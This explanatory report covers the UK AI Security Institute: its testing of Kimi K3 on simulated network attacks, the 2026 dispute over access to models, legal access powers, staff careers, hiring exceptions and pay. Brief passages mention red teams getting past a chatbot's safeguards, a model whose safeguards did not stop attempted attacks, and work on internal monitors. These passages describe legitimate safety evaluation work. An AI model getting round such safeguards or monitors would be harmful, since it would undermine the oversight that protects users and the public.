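For a criminal choosing between publicly available models, the American models' advantage over Kimi K3 would be smaller than in the table. The evaluators tested the American models with their outer safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do, but the public versions have those safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

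UK AISI had said that it would test Kimi K3 on its usual basis once the weights were public. Moonshot later released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. The institute could then test the model without Moonshot's cooperation, but anyone else could run it too, including people with no interest in safety. The institute still had to ask for access to the strongest American models, because the companies keep those weights private.

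### The access dispute of 2026

On 24 September 2026, two months after the joint assessment, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official said that the companies were American and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. According to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), the aim was to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models.

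Anthropic seemed to have complied already. It had released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a group of American organisations, and de Zoete acknowledged that the British institute hadn't received it. The company promised in its announcement to work with the US government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Kelly (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

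On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had since withdrawn the request and that American developers could again give Britain early access. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story, repeated the Telegraph's report but had no immediate comment from President Trump's representatives, OpenAI or Anthropic.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. The interruption was probably longer, because Anthropic had held back Mythos 5.1 before Politico's story appeared. As reported, the reversal only removed an objection, so the companies could share their models again but were not required to.

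In April 2024 the British and US governments had signed an agreement to test models jointly, share access to them and exchange staff. Their institutes published joint pre-deployment evaluations of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn and of OpenAI's o1 in December. This close partnership didn't protect the British institute when another part of the US government intervened. Until then, most worries about voluntary access had been that companies might change their minds. In September the companies' own government was the obstacle, and the British had no legal remedy against it or the companies.

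### Budgets, staff and the international network

The institutes vary widely in size, and only a few are large enough to test a frontier model thoroughly, even with full access. The table combines recent figures for Britain and the United States with older ones, mostly from Araujo and colleagues. Some amounts are annual and others are one-off or multi-year sums, so they show only rough scale.

| Body | Funding | Staff, where known | Legal position |
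|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff (2026) | Part of a ministry, with no power to demand a model |
| US centre | $10 million a year | About a dozen (2024) | Part of NIST, in the Commerce Department, with no regulatory powers |
| EU AI Office | €46.5 million to set up | – | Regulator under the EU's AI Act |
| Japan's institute | Unclear in 2024 | – | Part of an agency under the economy ministry, with no regulatory powers |
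| Singapore's Digital Trust Centre | $37 million to set up (2022) | – | Existing research body that the government designated as its institute |
| Canada's institute | C$50 million (2024) | – | Similar in outline to the British and American bodies |

Singapore is one of the countries that built their institutes on existing research groups. The British and American institutes have no independent legal existence, so their governments can rename them or change their remit without asking the legislature, as both did in 2025. Without separate legal status, an institute is quick to set up, but its staff have less protection when political priorities change.

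Governments announced an international network of AI safety institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and its members first met in San Francisco that November. By February 2026 it had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The new name describes the work more accurately. In July 2025 members published a joint exercise on testing AI agents, in areas such as fraud and leaks of sensitive information. A year later they met in Seoul to continue drawing up good practice for evaluations, along with a list of unsettled questions.

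The network is therefore active, but mainly as a forum for agreeing on how to test models. Without shared methods, two countries can test the same model and get results that nobody can compare. Agreeing on methods doesn't give a small member access to unreleased models, which the institutes have obtained from developers or through agreements between pairs of countries. Britain has continued to sign such agreements, with Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June. China's developers make the best open-weight models, but when Araujo and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024, the country had nothing quite equivalent to a government institute. It had a network of safety organisations with few visible links to the state.

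### Should the law require access?

Voluntary testing lets a company refuse when a test matters most. A developer has the strongest reason to refuse if it expects a bad result or is racing a competitor to release. In November 2026 Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee put "Lack of statutory powers for model access" second in a list of ten gaps in Britain's approach (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026). The other gaps include the absence of independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, compulsory reporting of incidents, and a power to stop. If an institute could demand a model but nobody could delay its release, the government would be better informed but no more able to act.

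The argument for relying on companies' goodwill is that it gives testers more access than a law would. A law has to specify what a company must hand over, and the company may hand over only that. Under voluntary arrangements, the British institute has received unfinished models and worked on companies' internal monitors, which the drafters of a law might not have thought to include. Araujo and colleagues expected the EU AI Office to stay behind Britain and the United States in developing evaluations, despite its stronger mandate, because it had less money, talent and access to the top companies. Their prediction only weakly supports the argument, since they made it soon after the office opened.

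Opponents of new powers also warn that companies will release models elsewhere first. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a non-profit that grew out of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The research found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure is consistent with regulation causing delay. But Britain had no law requiring access for testers when these delays occurred, so such a law can't explain the 7%. It is therefore hard to tell from these figures how adding one would affect releases.

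A British law wouldn't have settled the September dispute either. OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, would have faced a legal demand from the British government and a contrary request from their own. They might have postponed their British releases instead of choosing between the two. Access powers work best when companies operate from a government's territory or can't afford to leave its market, and Britain is in a weaker position than the United States or the EU on at least one of these counts.

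Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that UK AISI should depend less on early access to models. They want it to support British AI testing companies and to research neglected problems, such as how to identify AI agents and trace their actions. Other national institutes already use its open-source testing software, Inspect, which no foreign government can disable by withholding a model. Following their advice would make the institute more resilient, but it wouldn't show ministers what the next frontier model can do before it is released.

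Legal powers and voluntary cooperation may also support each other. If Araujo and colleagues are right that companies cooperate partly to avoid regulation, a credible threat to legislate makes them more willing to give access, but the threat gradually weakens if no law follows. The best arrangement may be a minimum legal right of access that testers rarely use, with voluntary agreements for deeper access. No country has tried this for long enough to show whether companies would stay as open once the law was in place.

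On 8 October 2026, Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, described the British government as struggling to agree on how far AI rules should reach and which risks they should address. Four days later the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, promised to legislate "wherever necessary" but not to rely on law alone. On 19 October the government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Smith reads the clause as giving ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, require tests of their models and impose sanctions on those that refuse. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* gives a narrower purpose, to learn how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Ministers would set the details later in secondary legislation (rules made under an act), after consulting industry.

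On 30 November Burnham took the softer approach. He asked AI companies to be transparent and to work with UK AISI on new standards, and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four principles for an international agreement, including that independent experts can check how developers manage risks. It contains no plan to make companies submit their models. The government promises to pass the cyber bill, but the announcement describes the bill's effect on essential services, data centres and IT providers and doesn't mention the clause on AI developers. The government also offers the institute's expertise to other countries. The announcement reports another £500 million for a package that covers frontier testing, cyber defence and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, but doesn't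 give the institute's share.

Either approach needs people who can do the testing. In his October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), the minister recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in the mills achieved little because the state couldn't enforce them. Parliament created a factory inspectorate in 1833, with four inspectors for thousands of mills. UK AISI has many more than four experts and far fewer developers to watch, but those developers want to hire the same people.

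## Who joined the UK institute, and where did they go next?

When the technology investor Ian Hogarth arrived in June 2023 to chair the taskforce that became UK AISI, its parent ministry had about 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar. Rajkumar had paused his PhD in April after the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, recruited him. Eleven weeks after Hogarth's arrival, the Frontier AI Taskforce published its first progress report. By then its researchers had more than 50 years of frontier AI experience between them, compared with Rajkumar's three. Hogarth counted this as a tenfold increase in the state's expertise, though the measure is crude because 50 newcomers with one year of experience each would have produced the same total.

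Some of the taskforce's early help came from people at other organisations. Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, who had co-founded the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, came on secondment to develop tests of models' social effects. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led the safety evaluation of OpenAI's Codex model, worked at the security firm Trail of Bits and ran its joint project with the taskforce on cyber risks. The taskforce said its own researchers had gained experience at two companies (DeepMind and Microsoft), two non-profits (Redwood Research and the Center for AI Safety) and one university centre (Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI).

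### Three professors

Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, became the taskforce's first research director in September 2023 while remaining an associate professor at the university. He founded the team that tests models' safeguards. He was still a research director after the institute changed its name in February 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team*, but by June 2026 its website no longer listed him among its leaders. The University of Oxford now describes him as a full professor and an expert adviser to the institute.

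David Krueger spent less time in government, and accounts of his role differ. He was an assistant professor at Cambridge, where his group worked on deep learning and alignment, when the taskforce announced that he would help plan its research before the Bletchley summit. Computer Weekly called the role consultative. *David Krueger*, a profile by the Canadian research organisation CIFAR, describes him as a former research director of the institute. Both could be right if the role grew after the announcement.

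Krueger kept his Cambridge post while he worked with the taskforce. In 2024 he left Cambridge for the University of Montreal and Mila, the AI institute that Yoshua Bengio founded. He then started Evitable, a non-profit that educates the public about the risks of AI, according to Common Dreams' *David Krueger*. He has taken leave from Montreal for 2026.

Christopher Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, became a research director at the UK institute in January 2024. Wadham College's *Christopher Summerfield is appointed Research Director at the UK AI Safety Institute* (2024) presented the appointment as an honour for a current fellow and did not suggest he was leaving. The University of Oxford's *Christopher Summerfield* lists both his professorship and his government post. He was still a research director in June 2026.

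Summerfield studies how people learn and make decisions, and uses neural networks as models of human learning. Gal's group has worked on medicine, astronomy and self-driving cars as well as machine learning theory. Of the three professors, only Krueger ran a university group that specialised in alignment. The institute therefore brought existing safety researchers into government and also gave two established professors from neighbouring fields a reason to work on AI safety for part of their week while letting them keep their chairs, though their job titles don't show how much time they spent on it.

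### Geoffrey Irving

Geoffrey Irving resigned from Google DeepMind in December 2023 to join the UK institute, where he started in April 2024. UKTN's *AI Safety Institute recruits Google DeepMind researcher* reported his appointment between those dates, when the institute had 24 researchers and hoped to triple that number by the end of the year. According to LawZero's *Geoffrey Irving*, he earned a doctorate in computer science at Stanford and worked on computational physics and geometry at firms including Pixar, then held research posts at Google Brain, OpenAI and DeepMind. At DeepMind he led the Scalable Alignment Team, which worked on the safety of both language models and more general AI.

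In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gave two main reasons. First, he thought safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He thought good solutions were likely given enough time, but every existing approach still had conceptual or experimental problems to solve before anyone could rely on it, and researchers had known about many of these problems for years. Second, companies faced constant pressure to put speed ahead of caution, even though most of their leaders and staff meant well. Irving believed governments could help companies coordinate on something safer, but governments first needed to understand the risks.

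Irving also thought he would have more influence at the institute than on a company's safety team. All of safety research was short of people, and the technical work closest to policy was especially short of senior people. He asked many people for advice before deciding, and all but one thought the institute was the better choice. He wanted more safety researchers to follow him, though not all of them.

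Irving's third motive was more personal. Safety work inside a company can speed up AI progress as well as make it safer. He accepted the argument that the benefits often outweigh the harm, but the tradeoff made him uneasy day to day, and he was relieved to do work he was confident was good overall. He was writing for the institute's website and ended by inviting readers to apply, so he had good reason to make a strong case for joining, though few recruitment pitches include doubts about the writer's previous career.

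Irving had to invent much of his job. During recruitment he asked what he would work on if the institute already had evaluations covered. When asked what he thought, he wrote a long list on a whiteboard. He helped to start a team on safety cases, which the institute later split into several teams. In his first few days he also checked the technical wording of the commitments that companies would make at the Seoul summit. At first he spent about 80% of his technical advice time on safety cases. By the end, as chief scientist, he spent about 20% of it on alignment and the rest across most of the institute's research teams.

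In May 2026 Irving announced that he was leaving the institute. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says that he is moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and promises to stay on as an adviser. He calls the institute his favourite job so far and says that his reasons for joining still hold. He describes no quarrel with ministers or officials and thinks that working inside government has in many ways become easier, so his departure does not appear to have been a protest.

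Irving moved to California for family reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic are both there, but he started a non-profit instead, which reflects a change of mind since he left DeepMind. When he left to advise on policy, he thought he was setting technical safety research aside, because the research he cared about seemed to need a company's models and computers. He now calls this "a bad take". Some experiments do need a company, such as large-scale training or work on the internals of the newest models. But people who work where those experiments are easy come to think of them as the important ones. This, along with some groupthink, leads company safety teams to try a narrow range of strategies.

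The non-profit launched as Sequent and has since become Resolution. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, reported on 15 June that it combined researchers from the institute's alignment team with Timaeus, a small organisation that works on alignment theory. Its founders hope to find stronger grounds for confidence in the safety of very advanced AI than company experiments can give, by pursuing several lines of theory and experiment at once and automating much of the work. They gave two reasons for not joining a company. If they find that alignment is harder than people hope, they can say so more loudly from outside. They also expected a company to draw them towards the same urgent, mostly experimental work as everyone else there.

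Resolution's founders want to build an organisation that is large for the field, with 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years and initial funding of $100–150 million, which is more than UK AISI's annual budget. They admit that they will compete with other organisations for a small supply of experienced researchers. Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts have already left UK AISI's alignment team to help found Resolution, and other members of the team joined them. That team had run the £30 million Alignment Project, which funds research elsewhere.

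In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Irving said the time to slow down AI development was "now". He thought it would be hard for one company or country to do alone, but that an agreement among fewer than ten people could achieve it. He has left government, but is evidently still worried about coordination, the concern that took him there.

### Jade Leung

Jade Leung also came from a company, but she worked on governance. She co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), then part of Oxford, and headed its research and partnerships from 2017 to 2020. According to BusinessCloud, she joined OpenAI as an adviser on governance and policy, became its governance lead in June 2022, and left to become the institute's chief technology officer in October 2023. The institute didn't launch until November, so she must have joined during the taskforce's last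 weeks.

In August 2025 Keir Starmer, then prime minister, also made Jade Leung his AI adviser, succeeding Matt Clifford. She held both jobs for about a year. On 23 September 2026, the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced that she would leave both full-time roles at the end of the month because of personal circumstances. She became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's new AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford.

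Leung still advises the government and has a formal position at the institute, so counting her as a departure would be misleading. But she stopped being a full-time leader there after almost three years, within months of Irving's departure. Her fellowship is also a part-time return to a university, six years after she left one.

### Junior researchers

Few of the institute's staff have careers like these. Rajkumar, with a doctorate on hold, and Xander Davies are more typical early recruits. Davies studied computer science at Harvard, where he founded and led a student AI safety group. He leads the institute's red team and is a doctoral student at Oxford under Gal, according to MATS's *Xander Davies*. He began his doctorate in 2024, according to Gal's research group, OATML. Davies was 25 when The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described his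 team getting past the safeguards of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. He had turned down the usual route to a technology job in San Francisco.

Davies's university supervisor set up the institute's work on safeguards, and Davies now leads part of it. Davies and his supervisor also wrote a June 2026 paper with other researchers on how people can cheat AI-assisted peer review.

Junior staff have gone on to non-profits too. Tom Reed worked mostly on pre-deployment testing at the institute, moved to GovAI, and then became a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, where he interviewed Irving, his former colleague. Pfau and Holness-Tofts went to Resolution. Peter Wallich was a senior adviser on AI risk at the institute before he joined the Constellation Institute, another AI safety organisation, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*.

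According to The New York Times, many staff turned down far larger pay packages at AI companies, and some call their time in government a "tour of duty", which suggests they never meant to stay for a whole career. Irving and Leung spent roughly two or three years in their full-time jobs, so their departures don't necessarily mean that anything had gone wrong.

### Changes at the top

None of the institute's directors came from a university or an AI company. The first, Oliver Ilott, was a civil servant who had run Rishi Sunak's domestic private office and, in the first year of the pandemic, the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. He became director of the taskforce in 2023 and stayed on when it became the institute. In 2025 the ministry promoted him to interim director general for AI.

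Adam Beaumont replaced him that autumn. He had worked in government since 2007, including as GCHQ's chief AI officer, and had some research experience from leading an AI laboratory. According to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, his appointment confirmed the institute's focus on national security and would probably strengthen its links with the intelligence agencies. He returned to GCHQ after about a year, so his time at the institute was much like a secondment, whether or not it was formally one.

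In August 2026 the institute announced Henry de Zoete as its new director and Nate Burnikell as its new chief strategy officer. De Zoete advised Michael Gove at the education department from 2010 to 2013 and was digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union. He also founded a start-up, Look After My Bills. As Sunak's adviser on AI, he led the work on the Bletchley summit and on setting up the institute itself. He left that job in July 2024 and became a visiting fellow at Oxford, according to Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role* (Trendall, 2026) reported his return in March 2026 as a part-time adviser on AI and investment. A Labour government chose him despite his close association with its Conservative predecessors, which suggests that the institute has support from both parties.

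Burnikell had been at the institute from the beginning, although UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* described him as joining it. He came from the civil service rather than research. He entered the service through an internship for students from poorer backgrounds, followed by its graduate scheme, and worked on Covid and on housing Ukrainian refugees. His official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, says that he was head of safety in the taskforce before it became the institute and later led the institute's technical research and evaluation teams as a deputy director.

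### The chief research officer and the new department

In June 2026, shortly after Irving announced his departure, the government advertised for a chief research officer. According to the AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer*, this person would lead the institute alongside the director, decide which technical areas to focus on, and represent the government in dealings with AI companies. Candidates needed a significant body of original research on frontier AI. The advertised salary was £230,000 to £240,000, well above what most of the institute's researchers earn.

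By the end of November the government had not publicly named a chief research officer for the AI Security Institute. De Zoete and Burnikell signed the institute's 30 November letter to Andy Burnham as its directors, and no chief research officer signed with them. The post was not among the institute's eight vacancies in October, though the institute was inviting interest from possible research directors. It may have chosen someone who is still working out a notice period or waiting for security clearance, failed to find anyone, or dropped the plan to fill the post. For now, Burnikell seems to share the leadership that the advertisement reserved for a researcher.

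When the Cabinet Office announced Leung's change of role, it promised a new adviser for the prime minister but did not mention a new chief technology officer. This gap matters because Summerfield is the only one of the five senior recruits with no announced change of role. The institute still has its technical staff and can keep testing models, but a company may find it easier to dismiss a worrying result if no well-known researcher is there to defend it.

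The institute has also changed departments. It began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which Burnham's government broke up in July 2026. *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet from 22 July, transfers responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. At the end of November, the institute's website still listed its old department.

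The AI Taskforce that Leung now advises is also new, and its only connection with the Frontier AI Taskforce of 2023 is that they share some people. It coordinates the government's whole AI strategy from the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported in August that Ilott, the institute's first director, leads the new taskforce. He now works closer to the prime minister than he did when he ran the institute.

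### What the careers have in common

| Person | Came from | Role at the institute or taskforce | Kind of move | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yarin Gal | Oxford | Research director from 2023 | Joint appointment | Oxford professor, adviser to the institute |
| David Krueger | Cambridge | Adviser, later described as research director, 2023 | Government role alongside university post | Montreal professor on leave, founder of Evitable |
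| Christopher Summerfield | Oxford | Research director from 2024 | Joint appointment | Both posts, as of June 2026 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | Research director, then chief scientist, 2024–26 | Resignation | Resolution, adviser to the institute |
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | Chief technology officer, 2023–26 | Resignation | Vice-chair, part-time Hoover fellow |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Doctoral study | The ministry's first frontier AI researcher, 2023 | Paused PhD | – |
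| Xander Davies | Harvard | Red team leader | Job combined with Oxford PhD | In post, as of May 2026 |
| Oliver Ilott | Civil service | Director, 2023–25 | Move within government | Head of the AI Taskforce |
| Adam Beaumont | GCHQ | Interim director, 2025–26 | Move within government | GCHQ |
| Henry de Zoete | Part-time government adviser | Director from 2026 | Move within government | In post |
| Nate Burnikell | Civil service | Head of safety, then deputy director, now chief strategy officer | Move within government | In post |

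Three of the five senior technical recruits came from university labs, but that majority depends on who is counted. If Krueger was only a consultant and is left out, universities and companies supplied two each. Leaving out Leung, whose field was governance, would raise the universities' share.

None of the three professors gave up a university post to join the institute, while Irving and Leung both left their companies. Measured by full-time work, companies probably supplied more of the institute's senior technical leadership than universities did, even though more of the individuals were academics. The institute's senior hiring therefore did little to reduce university faculties. It took some of the professors' time away from their students, but much less than a permanent move to a company would have.

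Most of the senior recruits kept some connection with the institute after leaving their original roles. Gal and Irving became advisers, and Leung became vice-chair. None of the five has since joined an AI company, which might ease fears that people use the institute to get better-paid jobs.

But five people are far too few to settle that question, and only four of them have given up their original roles. Even if half of all leavers went to companies, there would be about a one in sixteen chance that none of four randomly chosen leavers had done so. These four were also not chosen at random. They are prominent and could raise money or win fellowships in their own names. Governments and universities announce what they do next, but nobody issues a press release when an engineer leaves after 18 months for a job at Anthropic.

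The table is also a poor guide to where the other technical staff came from. The institute says they have experience in industry, academic and non-profit labs, but doesn't give the share from each. These careers don't show what the recruits would have done without the institute, either. Davies might have gone to a company in San Francisco or become a full-time doctoral student, so it's unclear whether the institute took a researcher from industry or from a university.

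## How does a government compete for these researchers?

In 2024 UK AISI took a hiring problem to the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator that checks whether British officials are hired on merit. The researchers UK AISI wanted were used to employers who took about a week from application to first day, according to the Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). A week is probably at the fast end, but government would have struggled to hire anyone in a month.

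The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after fair and open competition. A department has to advertise the post, assess every applicant against the advertised criteria and record the results. This can take longer than most researchers could keep a company's offer open. In early June 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for a new director and a chief research officer. Applicants for chief research officer sent a CV and a statement of up to 750 words, and those shortlisted then had a "fireside chat", a take-home task, an exercise with staff and a panel interview. The government announced a new director in August but still hadn't named a chief research officer by the end of November.

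The Incubator for AI, another team in the same department, had similar trouble. It spent only £5 million of its £12 million budget for the year to March 2025. The department blamed this mainly on recruitment delays, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Fudzilla. The incubator had 46 staff in June instead of the promised 70, although nearly 250 people had applied for its latest posts. Many of them may have been unsuitable.

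### Class approvals

Section 12 of the Act lets the Civil Service Commission exempt appointments from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. The Commission's *Exceptions* lists ten categories of exemption, the first of which is temporary appointments. Departments can usually apply this exemption themselves, but they need the Commission's prior approval if the salary reaches the minimum for pay band 2 of the senior civil service, the rank of director. That minimum appears to be about £100,000, the bottom of the salary range in *Director AISI*, one of the AI Security Institute's June advertisements. The institute's senior technical staff usually earn more than this, so it could need the Commission's approval to hire a software engineer under this exemption, as it would for a director.

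With a class approval, the Commission approves a fixed number of appointments before the department knows whom it will hire. The department that then housed the institute had to make a business case that the team was needed urgently and that the rest of government lacked the necessary skills. The Commission limited the type of role and the method of recruitment, and required technical and behavioural interviews. It allowed a small number of appointments at first, then raised the number after the institute had reported regularly and kept to the conditions.

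The hiring process is still demanding. Candidates for technical posts go through one or two skills assessments and two to four interviews, including a conversation with the leadership, according to the AI Security Institute's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*.

The Commission also publishes the names of senior recruits. In its *Operational transparency note November 2025* (2025), it committed to publishing details of exceptions at pay band 2 and above every month, and lists of those under class or bulk approvals twice a year. A bulk approval covers people the department has already named. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 33 people for April to September 2025, of whom 15 worked at the institute. They included the heads of testing and alignment and several software engineers, all on 24-month temporary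 appointments. The other 18 were on secondment, including 12 lawyers at the competition regulator and four academics advising the Foreign Office.

The Commission says it has extended the approach to other organisations since the pilot. It issued ten class approvals in 2024–25 (Civil Service Commission, 2025). One lets Australians spend up to five years in Britain's defence nuclear programme, learning how to build and run submarines.

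### Is this still fair and open?

Open competition makes it harder for ministers and managers to give public jobs to their friends, and gives outsiders a chance. AI safety is a small field in which many people know each other. An institute that can skip open competition might keep hiring from the same few companies and training programmes, and end up with staff who share the same assumptions. The Commission also helped to design the process it polices, and it seldom refuses requests. In 2024–25 it received 126 requests for new appointments at pay band 2 or above across government, and approved 114 as submitted and 12 in part.

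The Commission replies that Parliament provided for exceptions and that it used them with judgement and, in the words of its chief executive, Kate Owen, "not by lowering standards". The interviews test merit, the appointments are temporary, and the list of names is public. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* gives AI as an example of a field in which the civil service struggles to recruit. Exceptions also remain a small part of government hiring, at 4,498 of the 60,544 people appointed in 2024–25, or about 7%.

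This is a good answer about merit, since a coding test probably reveals more about an engineer than a 750-word statement does, but it is less convincing about openness. The published list gives each person's name, job title and length of appointment, but not their salary, their previous employer or how the institute found them. The institute does advertise, though. A 2024 notice from the AI Safety Institute invited applications for a post with the contract type "Temporary (not fair and open)", so outsiders could apply, but without the legal guarantees of an open competition. If the Commission added previous employers to its list, anyone could check whether the institute was hiring from too small a group of employers.

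### Pay

The institute pays engineers much more than other officials by adding an allowance to their salary. The 2024 notice offered a base salary of £54,710 and an allowance of £50,290 to £80,290, for a total of £105,000 to £135,000. The allowance roughly doubles a technical recruit's pay. The base salary alone is close to what the institute pays in policy jobs, such as the £54,415 to £64,995 listed in the AI Security Institute's *Strategy Lead*.

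The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) offered slightly more, and the salary could go higher. The table compares pay for that post and the chief research officer's with pay elsewhere. The professor's salary is only a rough guide, because British universities set professors' pay individually. The American figures, from the payroll study by Akcigit and colleagues, are for 2021, in 2015 dollars. They describe the best-paid 1%, so most researchers earn far less.

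| Post | Salary or earnings | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Research director at the institute, August 2025 | £105,000–£145,000 | Employer's pension contribution |
| Chief research officer, June 2026 | £230,000–£240,000 | Pension contribution of £66,631 or more |
| Full professor in Britain | Roughly £100,000 | Pension, consulting and second jobs |
| Top 1% of AI researchers in American universities | $392,000 (about £290,000) | Consulting fees |
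| Top 1% of AI researchers in American industry | $1.94 million (about £1.4 million) | Unexercised stock options |

Staff below the institute's senior leaders can earn up to £145,000, according to The New York Times, and many of them turned down company packages worth millions of dollars. A British professor could probably join the institute without a pay cut, but a star researcher from an American company might give up nine-tenths of their income.

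The government's pension is generous, but less so for most technical staff, because the institute contributes 28.97% of base salary, which excludes their allowance. On the 2024 base of £54,710, that would be about £15,850 a year, whereas 28.97% of £145,000 would be about £42,000. The chief research officer does better because the contribution applies to the whole salary, bringing the package to roughly £297,000 to £310,000. That is still only about a fifth of what the top 1% earned in American industry.

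Companies can offer shares, which may be worth more than the salary, but the government can't. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining, to avoid a conflict of interest. He called his choice "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the beginning of 2023, and in May 2026 The New York Times reported that it could soon be worth $900 billion, or 225 times as much. An early shareholder would have gained less, because the company issued new shares as it raised money, but even if this had halved the gain, £10,000 of shares would have grown to more than £1 million. Most start-ups do much worse than Anthropic, so a researcher who turns down shares is often giving up only a chance of such a gain.

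Pay also differs at the top of the institute. The June advertisements called the director and the chief research officer equal co-leaders, but capped the director's salary at £162,500, at least £67,500 below the chief research officer's. The government was therefore prepared to pay more for a leading researcher than for an administrator of the same standing.

### Nationality, vetting and length of stay

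Under the usual nationality rules, civil service jobs are open to British, Irish and many Commonwealth citizens, and to some people from the EU and Turkey. An American with no other connection to Britain wouldn't qualify, which would rule out much of the workforce in San Francisco. But the institute says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Xander Davies, for example, is American. Policy and operations staff still have to meet the usual rules.

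Security vetting is harder to get around. All recruits go through basic checks, and some posts need a higher level of clearance. A Counter Terrorism Check or Security Clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and Developed Vetting, the most demanding level, usually requires at least ten. A researcher who arrives from California on a 24-month contract might therefore not qualify for the first two until the contract is ending. In its advertisement for a research director, the institute stated a strong preference for people who could get the Counter Terrorism Check, so in practice it may favour those who already live in Britain.

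Vetting puts the institute at a disadvantage to both companies and universities. Companies also run background checks, but they can normally give new employees access to their models without requiring years of residence. Universities can usually employ foreign researchers under ordinary visa rules.

The institute asks research directors to stay for at least 12 months. The government expected the institute's chief research officer to stay for one year and its director for three, though neither expectation was legally binding. The government seems to have assumed that a leading researcher would be harder to keep than an administrator.

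### What the institute offers instead of money

For researchers who test models, the institute's best offer is probably the chance to work on several companies' models before their release. A university can't match this, and a company can normally offer only its own unreleased models. But researchers at a company can study its models in more depth, because companies don't tell the institute's researchers how they trained the models.

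September's dispute with the White House showed recruits how easily this access could be interrupted. If interruptions became frequent, the institute would lose one of its main advantages over a university and find it harder to hire the people who make companies want to work with it.

The institute also promises "ample compute", which should attract professors more than people who already work at the largest companies.

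Recruits also get closer to ministers than they could in most other jobs. The AI Security Institute's 2026 advertisement *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* offers "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. The chief research officer would advise ministers and the national security community directly. Company bosses can also see a prime minister, but as outsiders with a commercial interest. Professors can give advice without that interest, but they seldom see the classified information that officials use. A junior engineer at the institute may never meet a minister, but their results can reach one through colleagues in the same building.

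### Is it enough?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries. They link to the Commission's own account of class approvals, in which the regulator and the institute praise the scheme they devised together. That account gives the one-week norm for hiring in industry but not the institute's current hiring time, so it doesn't show how much time class approvals save.

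The institute's technical team appears to have stopped growing quickly. The institute described a "100-person technical team" in August 2025 and "over 100 technical staff" in June 2026. Both figures are round, so the team may still have grown somewhat. The institute made at least 15 senior appointments under class approvals during 2025, so if the total barely changed, many of its recruits must have replaced people who left.

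At least four of the eight listings on the AI Security Institute's job board in October 2026 were standing invitations to express interest. One was for research directors, a post the institute had also advertised 14 months earlier. The institute may want to hear from good people at any time, or it may have trouble filling its most senior technical jobs. The New York Times called recruiting "a challenge" in May, and the June advertisements listed attracting talented staff among both new leaders' duties.

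Most of the two-year appointments on the Commission's 2025 list run out in 2027, which will show more clearly whether the institute can keep its researchers. To keep them, it will need either the Commission's approval to extend their contracts or a fair, merit-based process to make them permanent. The Commission will probably approve extensions, since it refused only two of 49 requests to extend appointments at this pay level in 2024–25. The researchers may be harder to persuade, because two years of testing several companies' models will have made them more valuable to those companies.

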